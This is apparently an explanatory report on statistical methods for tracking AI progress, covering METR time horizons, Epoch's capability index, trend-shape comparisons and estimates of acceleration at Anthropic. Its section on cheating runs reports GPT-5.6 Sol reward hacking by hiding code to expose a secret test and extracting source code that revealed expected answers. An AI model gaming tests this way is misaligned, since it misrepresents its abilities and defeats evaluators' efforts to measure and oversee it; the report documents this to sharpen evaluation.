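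Over a shorter period, these corrections can affect whether progress seems to have sped up. A fit to the seven models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, all released within a year, gives a doubling time of 112 days. Using the private-task estimate for Opus 4.6 raises it to 130 days, and the 36% cut to the three newest models raises it to 153. Citing the width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

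Errors in the oldest models' time horizons deserve as much attention as errors in the newest models'. Halving the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 would shorten the nine-model doubling time from 133 days to 122, while halving that of Opus 4.6 would lengthen it only to 140. GPT-4 has the larger effect because its release date is more than twice as far from the average date.

### When task length and difficulty diverge

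Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt those early values. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Because difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible one.

Their starting point was Barry's shared-slope curve, which they compared with two models of their own:

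shared slope: log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

Model 1: log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Model 2: log-odds of success = α − β × θ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and α is the AI system's ability. In Model 1, f is a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can flatten or steepen but never fall, and it is the same for every system. In Model 2, each task has its own difficulty θ, which equals f(log₂ t) plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself.

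Model 2 also accounts for repeated runs tending to have the same outcome. In METR's data, a system's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, whereas about 60% would be expected if runs were independent.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both new models did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's original method on 11. For most individual AI systems the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes mainly from the pooled results.

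The improvement is largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three methods give nearly the same curves. This correction therefore affects the early part of the trend since 2023, while most of Barry's corrections affect the end. Nguyen and Fithian do not publish a new doubling time or dispute that growth has been exponential.

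They also found that, after rescaling, the ability scores α from Model 2 happen to match METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own time horizons do. METR's line may thus be a good measure of growth in ability, even where it is a poor measure of the length of tasks that AI can do. This matters for extrapolation because, even if ability grows steadily, time horizons would jump if task difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, and would grow more slowly if difficulty rises steeply there.

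### Runs in which the model cheats

All of these corrections assume that METR scored the runs correctly. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged ones. It normally counts cheating as failure.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on that rule. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

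| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | more than 270 | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, switching between reasonable curve shapes changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5, and leaving out public tasks changed it by a factor of 1.7.

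Each of the three rules can skew the estimate. Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for a strong model.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers reliable and has not added GPT-5.6 Sol to its chart. If the model were added to the earlier fit as the tenth model, dated to METR's report of 26 June 2026, the doubling time would be 137 days if cheating counts as failure, 122 days if runs with cheating are excluded, and 113 days or less if cheating counts as success. This is the only correction in which one model's score greatly changes a trend spanning more than three years.

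METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on its scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging risk, but a horizon chosen because it fits the trend could not also be evidence for it.

Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had cheated. If newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss a constant share of cases, undetected cheating will make growth look too fast.

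### Who the human testers were

The broadest objection concerns the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR recruited the testers for HCAST, its largest set of tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original time horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task, and many came from the same people. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that everyone else earned more by working slowly.

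Witkin also cites a comparison from METR's paper, in which the engineers who maintained METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers on real issues from that code. If experienced employees are the right standard, the published horizons are far too long.

METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert's would be, but it describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. By that standard, much of the gap between maintainers' and testers' times comes from a difference in background knowledge, not measurement error.

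In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the original study, describes other judgement calls. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, and the arithmetic mean would make tasks about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed attempts, because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler calculated that including failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. If the newest models' horizons rose by 47% and the oldest models' by 28%, the gap between them would grow by only a fifth of a doubling, which is very little over several years.

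Witkin disputes the argument that such errors affect only the level of the time horizons, because the errors may differ between tasks. Experts may save little time on very short tasks and a great deal on long ones. Correcting for this would narrow the range of task lengths and make progress look slower.

The size of that effect depends on how much progress the trend covers. Let R be the number of doublings in the measured horizons, and let F be the overstatement of the longest tasks divided by that of the shortest. Then

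corrected doubling time = measured doubling time × R / (R − log₂ F)

Kwa argues that even errors related to task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If such errors overstated that range by a factor of 5, the doubling time since 2019 would rise from 196 days to about 237. The trend since 2023 is more sensitive because it covers only 7.7 doublings, from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours. The same error would raise its doubling time from 129 days to about 185, above the upper end of METR's interval, which does not account for errors in the human times.

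F may be smaller. In recordings of 50 attempts, testers spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An expert would presumably save some of that time too, so the times for short tasks are also overstated. If short task times were overstated twofold and long ones fivefold, F would be 2.5 and the doubling time since 2023 would be about 156 days.

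True growth would instead be faster than measured if METR's best testers did its hardest tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises. Kwa reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Random error is a smaller problem than Witkin suggests. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 but leave the doubling time almost unchanged. Neither calculation rules out a bias that grows with task length. Timing the same experienced engineers on both short and long tasks would help measure that bias.

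### Comparing models with human reliability

The failed human attempts also allow a different definition of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to METR's human testers as well as to each model, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than that. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

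Algebra shows why the rates differ so much. If the human curve has its own slope B and 50% point H, and all models share the slope β, the curves cross at the task length t* for which

log₂ t* = (β × log₂ h − B × log₂ H) / (β − B)

Each doubling of the ordinary horizon h therefore produces β/(β − B) doublings of t*. The reported rates imply a ratio of about 3.6, which corresponds to a human slope 72% as steep as the models'. If the human slope were 60% as steep, t* would double every 2.7 months, and if it were 80% as steep, every 1.4 months.

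So the growth rate depends heavily on the slope of the human curve, which METR's data are poorly suited to measuring. Many testers failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If this happened more often on long tasks, the human curve would be too steep and the new measure would grow too fast.

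## Comparisons of trend models: whether AI progress has accelerated

A claim that AI progress has sped up compares two growth rates, so an error in either one can undermine it. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Epoch AI published three tests for acceleration, based mainly on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). All three found that the best models have improved about twice as fast since some point in 2024 as they did before. The recent pace is fairly certain, at 13.5 to 16.3 points a year across the refits below. The earlier pace is uncertain because estimates from Epoch's own scores range from under 3 to almost 11 points a year, depending on how one treats a handful of models from 2021 to 2023.

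### How the index joins benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. The ECI, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), joins many benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

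expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI score), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit estimates all these values at once from a table of results that is mostly empty. According to Epoch AI, an early version of the index had 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

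A benchmark's slope determines how many capability points separate a weak score from a strong one. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 capability points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) but 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a later version with 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch takes each model's best result on each benchmark, drops models with fewer than four results, and leaves out everything released before 2023. It rescales the scores so that random guessing earns zero and, where a benchmark contains known errors, the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its main problems. Dividing by 0.57, the share of problems without errors, raises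 a raw score of 10% to 18% and one of 40% to 70%. The odds of success rise 1.9-fold for the lower-scoring model and 3.5-fold for the higher-scoring one, so the correction widens the gap between them.

The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out 413 days apart, so growth between them is 17.7 points a year by definition. If better tests showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% larger than the current data suggest, Epoch would keep the lead at 20 points and all other distances on the scale would shrink by a factor of 1.1. A growth rate of 14.2 points a year would become about 12.9, but the ratio between two growth rates would stay the same.

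Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has tested it again. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in an early version, 146.8 in December 2025 and 147.1 in September 2026. Part of the first increase may come from a change in the upper anchor. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the anchor at launch was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, whereas later versions use GPT-5's best results.

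### Whether the points are equal steps

"Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI treats points this way, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, which is 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

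That equality comes from the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so questions about acceleration have no clear answer. In Epoch's December 2025 analysis, the trend bends at a score of about 129. Stretching the scale below 129 by a factor of 1.85 would straighten the trend and keep every model in the same order. The benchmark curves would then lose their standard logistic shape, which no law of nature requires.

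Time horizons offer a check, because they measure progress in doublings. Epoch's December data include both measures for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

| Period | ECI points a year | Time horizon doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (June 2024 to August 2025) | 17.7 | 2.5 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 5.4 | 1.8 |

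Both measures show faster progress in the later period, but their speedups differ by a factor of three. Between these three models, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 2.3 ECI points in the earlier period and 6.9 in the later one. At launch, Epoch estimated about five points per doubling. Comparisons based on three models are crude, and GPT-4's ECI score is especially uncertain, but Epoch's full fits differ in the same direction, with a 90% acceleration in the ECI and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons.

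Using a single scale also assumes that capability has only one dimension. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks that are trivial for humans are hard for AI models. If skills improve at different speeds, overall growth depends on how much weight the available benchmarks give to each.

### From 8 and 15 points a year to 6 and 14

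In December 2025, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 after it (13 to 18). The ratio of the two rates was 1.85, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

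The bent line scored 3.4 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion, and it scored better in about 80% of resampled data sets. A 3.4-point difference is moderate evidence on the scale Lohn used for training compute. Epoch later changed how it joined the two lines at a reader's suggestion, which moved the slopes by about 0.1 and the breakpoint by one day.

In September 2026, Epoch AI used only models released since 2023 and divided them into reasoning and non-reasoning models instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Scores rose by 14.2 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models and by 6.4 points a year across the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models.

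The two results look almost the same, but they differ in the starting date, the way of dividing the models, and the scores themselves. Epoch publishes the scores for both analyses, and refitting them with least squares separates the effects:

| Scores | First year of data | How the models are divided | Earlier or non-reasoning | Later or reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2021 | By date, April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
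| December 2025 | 2023 | By date, April 2024 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| December 2025 | 2021 | By type | 8.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | 2023 | By type | 6.2 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2023 | By type | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

When the models are divided by date, leaving out the four earliest greatly lowers the growth rate before the breakpoint, because only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus remain in that period and their scores are less than a point apart. The size of the speed-up would more than triple. Epoch wrote that its conclusions would not change substantially without the early data, which is true of the direction of the change but not its size.

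Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models lowers the later rate because reasoning models started out ahead. If the two lines have to meet, that head start makes the later slope steeper instead of appearing as a one-time jump. The drop from 15.5 to 14.2 therefore does not indicate that progress slowed in 2026. On the December scores, the reasoning models had a rate of 13.5.

The December data also seem to misdate Gemini 1.5 Pro, listing it with a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. In the early version of the index, the May release scored 126.4 and the updated model from 24 September scored 132.3. o1-mini had already passed that score by then, so the updated Gemini never set a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should take its place among the 17. With that change, the best breakpoint moves to mid-May 2024, the growth rates become 8.2 and 16.3, and the ratio rises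 from 1.85 to 2.0.

A single model matters more in the September analysis. Removing the first version of GPT-4 raises the growth rate of non-reasoning models from 6.4 points a year to 10.8, and lowers the ratio of reasoning to non-reasoning growth from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next model in its group, so its score strongly affects the fitted slope. That score is 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Removing o1-mini, the oldest reasoning model, only lowers the reasoning rate from 14.2 to 13.9.

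This weakens the case that reasoning models caused the whole speed-up. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. Either non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024 or GPT-4's score is too high. December's breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning models, and even the end of its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, comes before them. (Part of that gap may be an artifact. When scores jump, two lines that have to meet often bend too early, because the steeper line needs time to climb.)

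### The April 2026 comparison of trend shapes

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged trends by how well they predicted data they had not yet seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, built with a similar item response model
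- an index built the same way from the tasks in WeirdML's second version

Epoch prepared the data for each measure in four ways. For one, it kept only models that set a record on release, and for another, it kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For the other two, it turned the records into daily series, carrying the best score forward until the next record in one and drawing a straight line between records in the other. The straight-line version matters because companies have been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress when every release counts equally.

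Epoch then fitted eight trend shapes to each data set:

| Trend shape | Formula | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a breakpoint | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
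| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises steadily |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For time horizons, a straight line already means exponential growth, because the data are logarithms.

For the ECI, the test began with models released up to June 2024. Epoch fitted each shape to those models, measured its errors on later ones, then added the next observation and repeated this to the end of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the shapes by their errors over the following six months. To check whether a ranking was stable, Epoch removed each observation in turn, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series. Any shape that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a "best-performing" set. This rule is generous because, with 20 or fewer observations, a shape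 needs to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify. Epoch calls the technique approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics has accelerated since 2023. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures. It has a one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

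WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

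The three positive results are not fully independent, because the current ECI includes METR's time horizons, WeirdML and most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. It also notes that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

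The forecasting test has limits as well. The ECI portion covers less than two years, or fewer than four separate six-month periods. Epoch also knew about reasoning models when it chose the candidates, so the reasoning split had an advantage that no forecaster in early 2024 would have had. None of the eight shapes levels off, so the study could not have found a plateau.

### An S-curve for time horizons

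In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* predicted a plateau. Its data end with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released on 19 November 2025, so results from later models can test the prediction.

The paper's simplest model is a single S-curve with its inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is at exactly half its final height at that point. The best time horizons around then were 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite. The later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates for it, a little over 5 hours, is well above the ceiling.

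The curve appeared to fit very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's line, but the paper measured errors in minutes. A 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max therefore counts about 900 times as much as a 10% error for GPT-4, so the newest models almost completely determine the fit. METR's line minimizes errors in logarithms, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

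The paper's more elaborate model treats a time horizon as the product of two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

In this model, each ability follows its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. An S-curve's percentage growth rate is highest at the start and has halved by the inflection point, so the model implies a clear slowdown by now. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

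METR's version 1.1 tasks can't test that forecast, because the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had passed the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, with the record rising from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November.

The paper's theoretical argument is stronger than its curve fits. The paper proves that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points grows roughly exponentially at first, gradually slows, and flattens after the last inflection. A long exponential record could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and extrapolating it assumes that more will come. The paper acknowledges that curve fitting can't determine whether they will, and describes continued exponential growth as plausible.

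### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits each AI model's ability, each task's difficulty and the trend in ability over time in one Bayesian model. It tries four trends: a straight line (exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. On METR's version 1.1 data, all four predict left-out results about equally well. With the straight line, time horizons double every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

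The predicted dates for a 50% time horizon of one month or 125 years, with 95% intervals, are much further apart:

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
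| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Switching from the straight line to the quadratic brings the one-month date forward by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31.

Two trend curves can be close together over past data and still diverge widely in later years. Suppose time horizons have grown by 2.8t doublings after t years on one curve and by 2t + 0.4t² on another. Both curves reach 5.6 doublings after two years, and until then they never differ by more than 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. METR's change of task suite moved GPT-5's horizon by more than that. After five years, the first curve reaches 14 doublings and the second reaches 20, a 64-fold difference in time horizon.

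These results are compatible with Epoch's finding that growth increased around 2024. The Bayesian reanalysis finds that the data since then can't establish whether growth is still increasing. The version 1.1 data begin at about the time the trend bends, so they contain little evidence about growth before the bend. When the reanalysis adds METR's older results, a kink is visible that no single smooth trend captures well, but the reanalysis didn't try fitting a line with a breakpoint. A METR researcher replied that the S-curve and the quadratic would probably fit the full record since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. But in the refit with the older data, the four shapes still scored about the same.

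The method of comparison also makes a tie between trends more likely, because leaving out individual results tests how well a trend fills gaps between known results, not how well it predicts models a year ahead. Fitting a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date, barely moved the estimated date from the one set by the prior assumptions, so the data do little to constrain forecasts. All the uncertainty intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

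The definition of an 80% time horizon affects the dates too. One version uses a task of typical difficulty for its length, and another averages over all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones. Averaging over all tasks delays the one-month date by 11 months for the quadratic, 14 for the power law and 20 for the straight line, so the effect can exceed the year or so the post mentions. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. One likely reason for the difference is that the post treats estimated task times as if they were as accurate as measured ones, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty.

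### Claude Fable 5.2 and the September trend

Newer models can be used to test the September trend, which Epoch fitted to records up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it as one of the two models at the top of the index. The trend predicted 167.9 for its release date, 9 November, with a 90% range of 164.4 to 173.9. The score is about 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Because 174 is a rounded figure, the score could be just inside or just outside the upper end of the range.

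A result that high is only weak evidence of a new acceleration. The range is for the next record-setting model, which has a 5% chance of landing above it. If three models set records after the trend's data ended, the chance that at least one lands above the range is about 14%, assuming independent errors.

The scale may also have changed, because the trend uses scores from 1 September and Epoch has refitted the index since then. Between December 2025 and September 2026, refitting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.9 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 1.3. A shift of that size would be enough to move Fable 5.2 into or out of the range. The fitting method may have changed as well. The September analysis calculated its uncertainty from 500 resampled versions of the index, while Epoch's current documentation describes a Bayesian fit.

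A shift of that size has little effect on the growth rate, however. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 reasoning models raises their trend from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year, or to 15.3 if its score is first lowered by 1.5 points. A proper update would put all the models on the same version of the scale and include any other records set since June.

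## Company data: how much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Epoch's public index covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic has a version that also includes models a developer keeps for its own use, and in autumn 2026 it let METR analyze the scores. METR estimated that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline is also open to dispute, because OpenAI's models had already started improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's had not.

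### The AECI and its slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic described its index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic renamed the index AECI a day later so that readers wouldn't confuse it with Epoch's public leaderboard (Anthropic, 2026).

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Anthropic combined these results with Epoch's public data, but few results link the two sets, so an AECI score of 150 doesn't mean the same as a public score of 150. This weak link does little harm when Anthropic's models are compared only with each other, but it matters much more when the fit includes other companies' models.

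To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at the release of an earlier model and fits a line to each part:

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

*Overview*, from the same set of notes, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. The lowest value comes from putting the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, in that version, growth rises from 15.5 points a year before the breakpoint to 28.8 after it.

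A rough formula shows why the range is so wide. If the newest model is E points above the old trend, the old trend rises by b points a year, and the breakpoint was T years ago, then

slope ratio ≈ 1 + E / (b × T)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. The formula gives a ratio of about 2.2 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, and about 3.6 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, 61 days before. The second ratio is higher because the same 5.8-point excess is spread over less than half as much time.

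A late breakpoint also magnifies any error in the newest score. If Mythos Preview's score were 2 points too high, the ratio would be too high by 0.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and by 0.9 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

An error of that size is plausible, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, raising a score from 50% to 53% takes 1.5 capability points, while raising it from 95% to 98% takes about 12. When a model scores near 100%, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change its estimated capability a lot.

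### Was Mythos Preview above trend?

On Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead at 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, adding the two months since Opus 4.6 gives about seven months of progress in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the figure at more than eight months.

Epoch AI found a similar lead with a cybersecurity-only version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was not noticeably better than GPT-5.5. Part of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. An analyst who uses the early version's results will underestimate the jump.

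Cybersecurity is only one field, however, and Anthropic's index relies mostly on tests that Anthropic chose. If the company has tuned its models toward those tests, their AECI scores will be higher than independent testing would support. That would inflate the slope ratio only if the tuning had increased over time.

A model above the trend may not mean that progress has sped up. Leaked material described Mythos as a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. A developer that moves to a larger size gets a jump in scores, and growth may then continue at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, fits that explanation because Anthropic placed it only about 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. So the company's smaller models were still improving at roughly the old rate in spring 2026. Anthropic credited the upward bend to advances by human researchers,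 not to help from AI.

One model above the line was not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in slope, but the formula suggests that the ratio would distinguish them over time. If the 5.8-point jump were all that had happened, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 by one year after the breakpoint, because the same excess would be spread over a full year of growth.

### METR's estimate

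METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

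METR's main fit puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team held this view.

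| Basis of the estimate | Ratio of later to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, various breakpoints | 1.86–4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, main fit with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

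Epoch's index has the same scale problem. An assumption that stretches the upper part of the scale makes recent growth look faster, and one that compresses it makes growth look steadier. At 1.1, hardly any acceleration remains.

Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would mean that part of the acceleration is a measurement error. The second would affect comparisons between companies, but not Anthropic's own growth rate, as long as its tuning practices had not changed. The 1.4 figure also depends on the link between internal and public results, which was thin in April, so it isn't clearly the better estimate.

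METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

### Unreleased models

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. There was also an unreleased model from 2022.

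METR dated such models by when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Using these dates instead of public release dates changes the growth rate only if the delay between the two has changed over time. If the delay has been getting longer, a chart of public releases understates recent growth.

The new models also help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI), Zvi accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

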